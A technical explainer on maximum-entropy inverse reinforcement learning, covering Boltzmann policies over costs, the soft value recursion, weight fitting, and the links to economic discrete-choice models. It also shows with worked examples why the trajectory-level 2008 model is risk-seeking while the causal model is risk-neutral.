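# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a risk-neutral benchmark: Boltzmann policies over costs and their risk-sensitive generalisations

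## What does it mean to model an expert as a Boltzmann chooser over costs?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a cost function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and searches for behaviour that keeps the total low. IRL starts with a record of behaviour, usually from a person who does the task well (the "expert"), and looks for a cost function that would explain it. Most of the literature uses rewards to be maximised instead of costs, but a cost is just a reward with its sign flipped.

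Inverse reinforcement learning infers an expert's preferences, which can guide a robot where it has no example to copy. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. If it has learned that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets it has no record of, whereas memorised turns would be no help at the first intersection the expert never visited. Economists also infer people's preferences from their decisions over time, in a field called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest real-world application they know of fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per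 cent.

### The decision process and the inverse problem

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process. It has states s, actions a, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′, and a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The process either stops after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, or continues indefinitely with a discount factor γ below 1 that shrinks later costs.

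*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as such a process. Its states were more than 300,000 road segments, and its 900,000 actions were the transitions at intersections. The cost represented the mix of time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors that a taxi driver trades off, and drivers incurred no further cost after reaching their destination.

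A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy makes the expected total cost as small as possible, and one can find it through the cost-to-go Q(s, a), the total cost of taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. For an optimal agent the cost-to-go satisfies

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) min Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the minimum over next actions a′. The agent then takes whichever action has the smallest Q.

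A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions. The IRL problem is to recover c from a set of demonstrations, normally with the states, actions and transition probabilities known. To keep the search manageable, researchers often write the cost as a weighted sum of features and estimate only the weights. The taxi study used 22 features, including the miles of each road type and the number of hard left turns.

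Demonstrations never uniquely determine the expert's costs. If every cost is zero, all policies are optimal, including the expert's. Any constant cost has the same effect when all paths have the same length. When the agent can end the task early, a positive constant favours short paths, but a cost of zero still makes every policy optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the general point that no single experiment can show that the agent's reward is not constant.

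Ruling out constants does not help much. Ng and Russell, who gave three algorithms for IRL in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the difficulty degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. Multiplying all costs by a positive number leaves the best policy alone. So does a scheme of deposits. Charge the agent a deposit on entering each state and refund it on leaving, with the discount applied to match. In symbols, for any function h of the state, replace c(s, a) with

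c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

Over an infinite discounted task, the added terms cancel in sequence, leaving only −h of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The new costs can therefore look completely different from the old ones and still lead to identical behaviour.

More data of the same kind will not solve this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, an observation they credit to Russell (1998). How much this matters depends on how the costs will be used. Any of the equivalent cost functions will do for finding a good policy in the same environment, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds this tolerance into its formal framework. The choice among them matters for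 predicting behaviour in a new environment because, as Rawat and Rust point out, the deposits cancel only under the transition probabilities used to compute them. Two cost functions that imply the same behaviour on the old roads can therefore imply different behaviour once the roads change.

### Why a perfect expert makes a bad statistical model

Suppose an analyst assumes the expert is always optimal and scores each candidate cost function by the probability it gives to the demonstrations. An optimal policy generally puts all its probability on one action per state. If ninety-nine of the expert's hundred decisions are optimal under some cost function and one is not, that one has probability zero, and so do the demonstrations as a whole. A cost function that is nearly right then gets the same score as one that is badly wrong.

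The problem gets worse when the expert is inconsistent. A driver who turns left at a junction on Monday and right on Tuesday, with the same destination, can be optimal on both days only if the two turns have exactly equal cost-to-go. Enough inconsistency of this sort forces ties everywhere. Setting all costs to zero is the surest way to produce those ties, so assuming strict optimality pushes the analyst back toward that useless answer. Rawat and Rust call this problem statistical degeneracy. Different people in the same observed state typically choose differently, and a deterministic policy cannot explain the variation.

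Experimental evidence suggests that treating flawed demonstrations as optimal harms learning. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) added noise to the actions of a controller that keeps a simulated helicopter hovering, then gave five recorded flights of 100 steps each to two learning methods. One looked for costs under which the demonstrations beat the alternatives by a margin. It performed poorly because no cost function had an optimal trajectory that matched the flawed flights. The other treated the pilot as noisy, and the controller it learned did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost. The experimenters added the noise themselves in a simulation, which made the test easier for the second method, though human demonstrations are unlikely to be less noisy.

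### The Boltzmann policy

The standard repair is to let the expert choose at random, with cheaper actions more likely. A Boltzmann policy does this with an exponential:

π(a | s) = exp(−β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. The number β, which is zero or positive, is the inverse temperature. (The names come from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system at some temperature occupies a state of a particular energy.) In machine learning the rule also goes by "softmax", and in economics by "multinomial logit". The exponential is not an arbitrary choice, since it follows from asking for the most random policy that still matches certain averages in the demonstrations.

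The formula is easiest to read as odds. For two actions a and b,

π(a | s) / π(b | s) = exp(−β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]).

Each extra unit of cost divides an action's odds by e^β, which is about 2.7 when β = 1. At β = 0, costs have no influence and all actions are equally likely. As β grows without limit, the probability concentrates on the lowest-cost action, and the model again describes a perfect expert. Between these extremes, every action has positive probability, so a slip lowers a cost function's score without ruling that function out, and the score drops further when the slip adds more cost.

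The odds depend only on differences in cost-to-go, so adding the same constant to the cost-to-go of every action in a state doesn't change the policy. We can therefore infer from observed choices how much worse one action is than another, but not how bad either is. Because β multiplies these differences, the effect of a given β depends on the units of cost. For example, costs in cents with β = 0.01 give the same policy as costs in dollars with β = 1. Many papers fix β at 1 and let the scale of the costs determine how strongly the expert favours lower-cost actions.

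There is less agreement about what the randomness represents. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a way to model suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Economists prefer to assume that the agent makes no mistakes, and that each action carries an additional private cost or benefit that the agent sees and the observer does not. If these private terms follow a bell-like Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β, the agent's optimal choices look exactly Boltzmann to the observer. Rawat and Rust show that both accounts lead to the same choice probabilities, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone which is right, and we do not need to know in order to predict choices.

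### A safe action and a gamble

A single decision shows how a Boltzmann chooser handles uncertainty. The agent chooses between a safe action that always costs 1 and a gamble that costs 0 or 4 with equal probability.

The formula needs one number per action. For the safe action the number is 1. For the gamble the standard model uses the expected cost, ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. With β = 1, the probability of choosing the gamble is

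exp(−2) / (exp(−1) + exp(−2)) = 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.269.

The probability of taking the gamble would be 0.5 at β = 0, about 0.119 at β = 2, and less than 0.01 at β = 5. At β = 1, the agent takes the gamble about 27% of the time, although the gamble is worse on average. This does not reflect a preference for risk, because the agent would choose a certain cost of 2 over a certain cost of 1 exactly as often.

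That last comparison illustrates what "risk-neutral" means. A risk-neutral agent cares only about the average cost, so it is indifferent between a sure cost of 2, a coin toss between 0 and 4, and a gamble with a 2% chance of costing 100 and a 98% chance of costing nothing. A risk-averse agent would accept a higher average cost to avoid the spread, so it treats such gambles as if they cost more than 2. A risk-seeking agent treats them as if they cost less. The risk-sensitive models compared with the standard one below keep the safe action, the value of β and the exponential rule unchanged. They change only the number that stands for the gamble, which they obtain from a risk measure, a rule for turning an uncertain cost into a single figure.

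### Why people may not be risk-neutral

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, object that IRL typically assumes people are risk-neutral, though they are often far from it. If a car or robot is designed on the assumption that the people around it weigh a small chance of a crash by its expected cost, its predictions of what they will do may be badly wrong.

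The classical way to allow for risk aversion is expected utility theory, which dates from the 1940s. It transforms the costs before averaging them, so that a cost of 4 might count more than four times as much as a cost of 1. This accounts for plenty of ordinary caution, but it leaves the probabilities unchanged and treats known odds and guessed odds the same way.

Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that many reasonable people do make that distinction. In one of his problems, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. When drawing a red ball pays $10, people overwhelmingly ask to draw from the first urn. They still do when the prize is for drawing a black ball instead.

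No set of beliefs about the second urn can explain both choices. Let q be the probability of red that a person assigns to it. Preferring the first urn when red wins means that q is below one half, but preferring it when black wins means that 1 − q is below one half, so q is above one half. Changing how much the person values $10 does not remove the contradiction, since the prize is the same in every case. Ellsberg called the behaviour "deliberate and orderly" and said that a simple decision rule could describe it. *Ellsberg 1961* (Moscati, 2024) describes the article as a seminal contribution to the theory of decisions under uncertainty.

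Decision theorists speak of risk when the probabilities are known and of ambiguity when they are not. The distinction matters for IRL because the analyst computes expected costs from transition probabilities that the expert may not know. Singh and colleagues assume in their model that the expert knows which disturbances can occur but not how likely each one is. In the safe-or-gamble example, the agent knows that the two outcomes are equally likely, so there is no ambiguity.

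### What the risk-neutral model is for

Singh and colleagues tested their risk-sensitive model on ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. The model captured the participants' behaviour more accurately than a risk-neutral model did, especially where a collision was possible. The risk-neutral model serves here as a benchmark for how much accounting for risk sensitivity improves accuracy.

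However, we cannot infer the cause of an improvement from its size. Three different agents would choose the gamble about 10 times in a hundred rather than 27: a risk-averse agent with β = 1 who treats the gamble as a sure cost of 3.2, a risk-neutral agent who chooses more consistently, with a β of about 2.2, and a risk-neutral agent with β = 1 who thinks the bad outcome has a probability of 0.8. A benchmark that holds β at 1 and assumes correct beliefs will predict all three less accurately than the risk-sensitive model, even though only the first is risk-averse. To test whether attitude to risk explains the better predictions, the benchmark has to differ from the risk-sensitive model in its treatment of risk and in as little else as possible.

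## Why does maximum entropy lead to a Boltzmann policy?

The exponential in a Boltzmann policy comes from a general rule for choosing a probability distribution when we know a few averages and nothing else. The rule relies on entropy, which measures how unpredictable a distribution p is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The principle of maximum entropy, which goes back to Jaynes (1957), is to choose the highest-entropy distribution that agrees with the known averages.

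Suppose three actions have costs of 1, 2 and 3, and we know only that a person's average cost is 1.5. Choosing the first two actions equally often would give this average, and so would choosing the first action 75% of the time and the third 25%. But each of these distributions rules out an action, and the average gives us no reason to do that. The maximum-entropy distribution gives the three actions probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. Each extra unit of cost multiplies the probability by 0.434, so this is a Boltzmann policy with β ≈ 0.83.

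### A guarantee about prediction

Using the most random distribution to describe a person's behaviour needs justification. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, note that the usual rationales are controversial and develop a different one, which Topsøe had described in 1979. A forecaster announces probabilities q and incurs a loss of −log q(x), known as log loss, when outcome x occurs. An opponent chooses the true distribution from all those with the required averages. The forecaster minimises the worst-case expected loss by announcing the maximum-entropy distribution.

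The logarithm of a Boltzmann probability is a linear function of cost, so the forecaster's expected loss depends only on the average cost, which the opponent cannot change. In the three-action example, the loss is 0.901 whether the person splits evenly between the two lowest-cost actions or mixes the lowest-cost action with the highest-cost one. If the forecaster announces any other distribution, the opponent can pick the maximum-entropy distribution, and the loss then exceeds 0.901 because the true distribution is the unique best forecast under log loss.

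This is an argument for a cautious forecast, but it provides no evidence that people randomise this way. Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether to use maximum entropy. They point out that worst-case reasoning has problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. They also show that other penalties lead to different kinds of entropy and families of distributions, so the exponential form depends on scoring forecasts by log loss.

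### Matching the expert's features

To apply the principle to an expert, we need to decide which averages to match and which entropy to maximise. We usually match the expert's average feature totals, such as the average miles of motorway per trip. If the expert's cost is a weighted sum of these features, any policy with the same expected totals has the same expected cost, so we can match the expert's performance without knowing the weights. Many policies can match these totals, and maximum entropy selects one of them.

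The choice of entropy matters because the expert doesn't know the future. Consider a van driver who takes a shortcut that may turn out to be flooded. An analyst who reads the whole record and finds the van at the flood can be certain that it took the shortcut. The driver had no such information when choosing. Ziebart and colleagues therefore proposed in 2010 to maximise the causal entropy, which scores each action using only what the agent knew at the time:

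H(π) = E[−Σ log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ)],

where the sum runs over the steps t of the task. The formula includes the randomness of the agent's own choices and leaves out the randomness of the environment. (The 2008 model maximised the entropy of whole paths, which amounts to the same thing only when the environment is deterministic.) Ziebart and colleagues also extended the forecasting guarantee to this setting. Among forecasters who predict each action from past states and actions alone, the one who uses the maximum-causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss.

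### Deriving the policy

Let f(s, a) be the list of features for taking action a in state s, let F be the total over a whole run, and let F̂ be the expert's average total. We want the policy that maximises H(π) subject to

E[F] = F̂,

with the probabilities in each state summing to one. For simplicity, take a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

The standard method is to form a Lagrangian, which replaces each constraint with a penalty whose size, the multiplier, we adjust until the constraint holds. Writing the multipliers for the features as βθ gives

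L(π, θ) = H(π) − βθ · (E[F] − F̂).

Now define a cost c(s, a) = θ · f(s, a). The term in F̂ doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising L over policies is the same as minimising

(expected total cost) − H(π)/β.

The multipliers therefore act as cost weights. The most random policy that matches the given averages is also the policy of an agent who minimises cost but receives a bonus for randomness. The constraints determine only the product βθ, so we can fix β in advance.

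The next step is to differentiate with respect to a single probability πₜ(a | s). Let dₜ(s) be the chance of being in state s at step t, and let μₜ(s) be the multiplier that makes the probabilities in s sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

dₜ(s) [−log πₜ(a | s) − 1 − βQₜ(s, a)] + μₜ(s) = 0,

where Qₜ(s, a) collects everything that follows from the choice:

Qₜ(s, a) = c(s, a) + E[sum over later steps k of c(sₖ, aₖ) + (1/β) log πₖ(aₖ | sₖ)].

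The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the last term lowers the cost-to-go. It is the randomness bonus on the agent's later choices. Solving for the policy, we get

log πₜ(a | s) = −βQₜ(s, a) + (a term that depends only on s and t).

Taking exponentials and choosing the last term so that the probabilities sum to one produces the Boltzmann policy.

Gleave and Toyer warn that the problem is not convex in general, whereas Ziebart and colleagues treat it as convex, but the two statements concern different variables. Expected features multiply probabilities from different steps, so the problem is not convex in the separate πₜ. If we work instead with the probability of a whole sequence of actions, given the states as they appear, the constraints become linear and the problem is convex. The solution then has the form above as long as some policy matches the features while giving every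 action positive probability.

### The soft value and the recursion

Computing Q from its definition would mean enumerating every possible future. A recursion avoids this. Define the soft value of a state as

Vₜ(s) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(−βQₜ(s, a)),

with the sum over actions. This function of the costs-to-go is the softmin, a smooth version of the minimum. The policy becomes

πₜ(a | s) = exp(−β[Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s)]),

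and taking logarithms shows that Qₜ(s, a) + (1/β) log πₜ(a | s) equals Vₜ(s) for every action a. The long sum in the definition of Q therefore collapses to the soft value of the next state s′:

Qₜ(s, a) = c(s, a) + E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)].

The soft value is zero once the task is over, so we can compute earlier values by working backwards from the last step. The recursion is the same as for an optimal agent, except that a softmin replaces the minimum. The environment's randomness enters only through the expectation of the next soft value, so the model is risk-neutral.

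The softmin has a second meaning, which the rest of the theory uses constantly. It is the lowest achievable value of mean cost minus entropy/β. To prove this, take any distribution q over the actions in a state, and replace each Q(a) with V − (1/β) log π(a), which is the identity just derived. Then

Σ q(a) Q(a) − H(q)/β = V + (1/β) Σ q(a) log[q(a)/π(a)].

The final sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and π, which is never negative and is zero only when q = π. So no distribution gets below V, and the Boltzmann policy reaches it. Applying this at each stage, from the last to the first, shows that the soft value of the starting state is the minimum over all policies of expected total cost minus H(π)/β.

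For the agent who chose between a safe cost of 1 and a gamble with an expected cost of 2, the mean cost at β = 1 is 1.269 and the entropy is 0.582. Subtracting this entropy bonus from the mean cost gives a soft value of 0.687, which is lower than the cost of either action. The softmin of n actions can fall below the true minimum by as much as (log n)/β.

With an infinite horizon and a discount factor γ, we put γ in front of the expectation and look for values that the recursion leaves unchanged. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so there is exactly one solution and repeated passes converge to it. This argument fails when the agent cares about long-run average cost, because nothing is discounted. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) recovers convergence by subtracting a fixed component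 from the transition probabilities, under conditions that keep the process mixing. It studies a large population in which each agent responds to the average behaviour of the rest.

### Fitting the weights

So far the weights θ have been whatever makes the features match. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most probable, gives the same answer. The log-probability of the actions in one demonstration is

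−β Σ [Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ)].

Substitute the recursion for Q. If the next states in the data occur as often as the transition probabilities imply, then on average the expected soft value at each step cancels against the actual soft value at the next one. What remains, per demonstration, is

ℓ(θ) = β[V₀(s₀) − θ · F̂],

where s₀ is the starting state. Since V₀(s₀) is a minimum over policies of θ · E[F] − H(π)/β, its slope in θ is just the expected feature total under the minimising policy. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

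∇ℓ(θ) = β(E[F] − F̂),

the model's expected features minus the expert's observed features. If the model drives through water more often than the expert does, the cost of water goes up. The gradient vanishes when the features match, which was the original constraint. And because a minimum of straight-line functions is concave, so is ℓ, and gradient steps cannot get stuck on a false peak.

The cancellation is exact only with unlimited data. In a small sample, the next states will not occur in the right proportions, but Gleave and Toyer describe the result as a reasonable approximation for large datasets. The likelihood view also allows costs that are not linear in θ, such as neural networks. The maximum-entropy justification does not apply to these costs, though Gleave and Toyer report that they still seem to work well in practice.

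The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Backward pass: starting from the final step, compute Q, V and π for the current weights.
2. Forward pass: starting from the initial state, compute how often the policy takes each action in each state, and add up the expected features.
3. Gradient step: move θ in the direction of expected minus observed features.

### One iteration by hand

The van driver from the earlier example can take the main road, which takes 3 hours, or the shortcut, which takes 1 hour but ends at a flood half the time. At the flood, the driver can go through the water, which takes 1 more hour, or go round, which takes 3 more. The features are hours and water crossings. In 20 recorded trips, the driver took the main road 8 times and the shortcut 12 times. The driver met the flood on 6 of the shortcut trips and went through it twice. The observed averages are 2.5 hours and 0.1 crossings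 per trip.

We first set β = 1 and the weight on each feature to 1. The backward pass begins at the flood, where going through costs 2 and going round costs 3, so the soft value is 1.687. At the start, the shortcut has a cost-to-go of 1 + ½ × 1.687 = 1.843, compared with 3 for the main road.

| Action | Cost-to-go | Probability when available | Uses per trip, model | Uses per trip, driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
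| Main road | 3.000 | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut | 1.843 | 0.761 | 0.761 | 0.6 |
| Through the flood | 2.000 | 0.731 | 0.278 | 0.1 |
| Round the flood | 3.000 | 0.269 | 0.102 | 0.2 |

The forward pass gives the fourth column. For example, the van reaches the flood on 0.761 × ½ = 0.380 of trips and drives through it on 73.1% of those trips. Adding up the features gives 2.064 hours and 0.278 crossings. The gradient is therefore −0.436 for hours and +0.178 for crossings, which means this driver minds time less and water more than we assumed.

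A gradient step of size 1 changes the weights to 0.564 and 1.178. Another pass with these weights gives 2.36 hours and 0.16 crossings, so the step closes about two thirds of each gap. The average log-likelihood per trip rises from −1.030 to −0.884. The maximum is −0.864, which the algorithm reaches with weights of about 0.405 for an hour and 1.504 for a crossing.

### The same model in economics

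Economists derived this recursion more than twenty years earlier, without mentioning entropy. Rust (1987) extended McFadden's model of one-off choices to decisions over time, and the result became the standard dynamic discrete choice model. Its agent makes no mistakes and takes the action with the smallest Q(s, a) − ε(a), where ε(a) is a benefit that the analyst cannot see.

The agent receives a fresh set of private benefits in each period, all independent Gumbel draws with scale 1/β and mean zero. The Gumbel (or type 1 extreme-value) distribution is convenient because the largest of several Gumbel variables is again Gumbel. Leaving out the constant that sets the mean to zero, the probability that ε(b) − Q(s, b) is below x for every action b is

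Π exp(−exp(−β[x + Q(s, b)])) = exp(−exp(−β[x + V(s)])),

where Π denotes the product over actions and V is the same soft value as before. The lowest net cost therefore averages V(s), and a similar calculation gives the Boltzmann formula for the probability that each action is the best one. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the full proof. With matching scales, the two models have the same costs-to-go, the same policy and the same distribution of observed behaviour. If the private benefits have a nonzero mean, every cost-to-go shifts by the same constant and the policy stays the same.

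This reading explains why the soft value is lower than the cost of any available action. An agent who sees the private benefits before choosing can exploit them, and having more actions makes a large benefit more likely. Rawat and Rust show that when the agent chooses an action, its private benefit is on average −(1/β) log π(a | s). Averaging this over actions gives exactly the entropy bonus. An economist evaluating a policy change will count the bonus as a real gain to the agent, but someone who regards the randomness as error has no reason to.

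It is also hard to derive the same model from error alone. Suppose the van driver makes Boltzmann mistakes at every junction but gets no benefit from them. A driver who foresees these mistakes would assess the flood at its mean cost of 2.27 and take the shortcut with probability 0.70 instead of 0.76. A driver who expects to choose perfectly from then on would assess it at 2 and take the shortcut with probability 0.73. Rawat and Rust point out that Bayesian IRL, a method from 2007, uses the second version, applying Boltzmann choice to a perfect optimiser's costs-to-go. The equivalence with economics holds only when the agent's assessment of the future includes the entropy bonus.

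Some theories try to explain the entropy bonus in terms of the effort of thinking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites models in which an agent spends energy to find out which option is best. Rawat and Rust discuss a similar result by Matějka and McKay (2015), in which Boltzmann probabilities arise when the agent is penalised for acquiring information about the options. They note that this result covers a single decision, and that extending it to sequences would require modelling what the agent learns along the way.

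Current research mostly assumes the equivalence and works on estimation. Rust's original algorithm has the same structure as the three steps above, with the recursion solved inside a search over weights. This is slow when there are many states. Hotz and Miller (1993) avoided solving for the best policy at every trial value of θ by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data and using them to compute the costs-to-go. Rawat and Rust report a more recent method by Oğuz and Bray (2026) that speeds up estimation up to a thousandfold, and one by Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) that needs no model of the transitions. Methods without a transition model still assume that the agent's beliefs match the real transition probabilities.

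Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, construct confidence intervals for the estimates without assuming a particular form for the costs. Their estimators use the fact that −(1/β) log π(a | s) is a cost function that reproduces the observed policy, with a soft value of zero in every state. It differs from the true cost only by terms that cancel in expectation when two policies are compared in the same environment, so it gives the correct difference in their expected costs.

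### Duplicated actions

The main weakness of the Boltzmann form is that it depends on how the analyst lists the actions. In the earlier choice between the safe action and the gamble, with β = 1, listing the gamble twice under different names raises the probability of gambling from 0.27 to 0.42 and lowers the soft value of the state from 0.687 to 0.449, even though the agent's real options haven't changed. In general, n copies of an action have the same effect as a single action whose cost is lower by (log n)/β. The recursion carries the lower soft value back to earlier states, so the model also becomes more likely to enter states where the analyst has listed more actions.

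The cause is a property that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two actions do not depend on what else is available. Each copy of the gamble therefore has the same odds against the safe action as the original did. In the economic version, the error is drawing a separate private benefit for each copy, when two names for one action should share a single draw.

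*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) tested whether people behave this way. Participants chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A separate group saw two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there and equally long. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, but 41% of this group went left. The paper's alternative model, which gives a path less weight when many others resemble it, predicted no change from 47.5%. With only 37 people in the group, the result is enough to reject the Boltzmann prediction but not to tell whether the extra paths had a small effect or none.

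If two of three actions lead to the same place, maximising the entropy of actions sends the agent there two thirds of the time. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) proposes maximising the entropy of the next state instead, which in a deterministic environment has the same effect as merging the duplicate actions. This suits a robot exploring its surroundings, but it is less suitable as a model of a person in a random environment, because the entropy of the next state includes randomness that the person did not choose.

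Duplicates can also distort conclusions about risk. Suppose a risk-neutral person takes the gamble 27% of the time, but the analyst lists it twice. The standard model now predicts 42%. To predict 27%, a risk-sensitive model would have to treat the gamble as a sure cost of 2.69 instead of 2. That model would fit better than the standard one, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the person is risk-averse.

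## Is the standard maximum-entropy model actually risk-neutral?

Two models are called "maximum-entropy IRL". The causal model derived above is risk-neutral towards the environment's randomness. The older trajectory-level model, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, is risk-seeking when actions have uncertain outcomes.

### Summing over futures

The trajectory-level model gives a probability to each whole path, meaning a complete sequence of states and actions:

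P(path) ∝ exp(−total cost of the path) × Π p(s′ | s, a),

where the product runs over the transitions in the path and β is 1. A path is likely if it is cheap and if the environment readily produces it.

To find out how such an agent acts, we add up the weights of the possible futures. Let Z(s, a) be the total weight of every way of continuing from state s after action a, and let Z(s) be the sum of Z(s, a) over actions. The probability of choosing a is then Z(s, a)/Z(s). Every continuation starts by incurring the cost c(s, a) and moving to some next state, so

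Z(s, a) = exp(−c(s, a)) Σ p(s′ | s, a) Z(s′).

Now write Q(s, a) = −log Z(s, a) and V(s) = −log Z(s). The policy is again a Boltzmann policy, and V is again the softmin of the costs-to-go. The difference appears when we take logarithms of the last equation:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) − log E[exp(−V(s′))].

The causal model has c(s, a) + E[V(s′)] instead. Jensen's inequality tells us which is larger. The exponential is a convex function, so its average is at least as large as its value at the average: E[exp(−V)] ≥ exp(−E[V]). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

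−log E[exp(−V(s′))] ≤ E[V(s′)],

with equality only when all the possible next states have the same soft value. The trajectory-level model therefore never assesses an uncertain action as more costly than the causal model does, and it usually assesses it as less costly. In effect, it applies a softmin to the environment's moves as well as to the agent's own.

In the choice between a safe cost of 1 and a gamble that costs 0 or 4 with equal probability, the gamble's assessed cost falls from its expected value of 2 to −log(½ + ½e⁻⁴) = 0.675. This is below the safe cost of 1, and the probability of gambling rises from 0.269 to 0.581.

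| Path | Cost | Weight | Probability in the model | Probability with a fair coin and the same policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 0.368 | 0.419 | 0.419 |
| Gamble and win | 0 | 0.500 | 0.570 | 0.290 |
| Gamble and lose | 4 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.290 |

According to the model, the agent wins 98% of its gambles on a fair coin. No policy can produce this distribution.

The cost of losing hardly matters. If it rises from 4 to 4 million, the gamble's assessed cost goes from 0.675 to 0.693, and the agent still gambles 57.6% of the time. A less noisy agent behaves even more recklessly. With β restored, the recursion becomes

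Q(s, a) = c(s, a) − (1/β) log E[exp(−βV(s′))],

which is an entropic risk measure with a risk-seeking parameter. The agent prefers the gamble once β exceeds about 0.61. At β = 5 it gambles 98.7% of the time, while the causal model's agent does so less than 1% of the time. As β grows without limit, the causal agent settles on the action with the lowest expected cost, and the trajectory-level agent settles on the action with the lowest cost in its best case.

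None of this happens in a deterministic environment. The expectation covers a single next state, so the logarithm undoes the exponential and both recursions reduce to c(s, a) + V(s′). Gleave and Toyer prove that the causal model's path probabilities then take the 2008 form exactly, provided the starting state is also fixed. If the starting state were random, the path formula would also assign too much probability to favourable starting states.

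### Where the optimism comes from

The usual explanation concerns entropy. For a fixed starting state, the Shannon entropy of whole paths splits into two parts:

H(paths) = (entropy of the transitions) + (causal entropy of the actions).

Gleave and Toyer point out that maximising the total entropy biases the agent towards actions with uncertain outcomes, and Rawat and Rust explain the risk-seeking the same way. In our example, the coin toss adds log 2 = 0.693 to the entropy of any path that includes the gamble. An agent with β = 1 that received this as a bonus would treat the gamble as costing 1.307 instead of 2, and would choose it 42% of the time.

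This explains the direction of the bias but not its full size, since the trajectory-level model gives 58%. The 42% figure is calculated with the coin kept fair, and the rest of the bias comes from letting the odds change.

A parallel literature treats control as probabilistic inference, which makes the changed odds easier to see. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, attaches a pass-or-fail variable to each step, with probability exp(−cost) of passing, and asks which paths are likely given that every step passed. With all actions equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the 2008 path formula and the recursion derived above. A gambler who wins always passes, and one who loses passes with probability e⁻⁴, or about 2%, so a gambler who passed almost certainly won. This inference about the past is sound, but using it as a plan is a mistake because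 the agent cannot control whether it wins.

Levine describes the resulting agent as one that controls both its actions and the environment's dynamics, but incurs a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving the dynamics away from their true probabilities. In the example, the agent raises the chance of winning from 50% to 98.2%. This lowers the gamble's expected cost from 2 to 0.072 and adds a penalty of 0.603, for a total assessed cost of 0.675. An agent can always secure an outcome of probability p for a penalty of −log p, however bad the alternatives are, which is why a loss of 4 million made so little difference.

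Gleave and Toyer illustrate the same point with an agent that can reach a goal by a long, certain path or by a shortcut that fails half the time. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −100 for failing. The safe path always has the better expected result, yet the trajectory-level model predicts that an agent that discounts the future heavily enough will favour the shortcut.

The remedy is to forbid the agent from changing the dynamics. Levine looks for the path distribution closest to the 2008 one among those with the true transition probabilities, and shows that the recursion then contains the expected soft value of the next state, which gives the causal model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also treats the optimism as an artefact of exact inference that this restriction corrects.

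### What the 2008 paper assumed

Ziebart and colleagues derived their maximum-entropy formula for deterministic environments and reached the version for random transitions through an approximation, without setting out to model a risk-seeking agent. They first imagined drawing the outcome of every action in advance, which makes the environment deterministic. The original formula then applies to each draw, and one can average its path probabilities over all possible draws. This average is generally intractable, so they simplified it by assuming that the randomness has "a limited effect on behavior" and that the normalising constant is the same for every draw.

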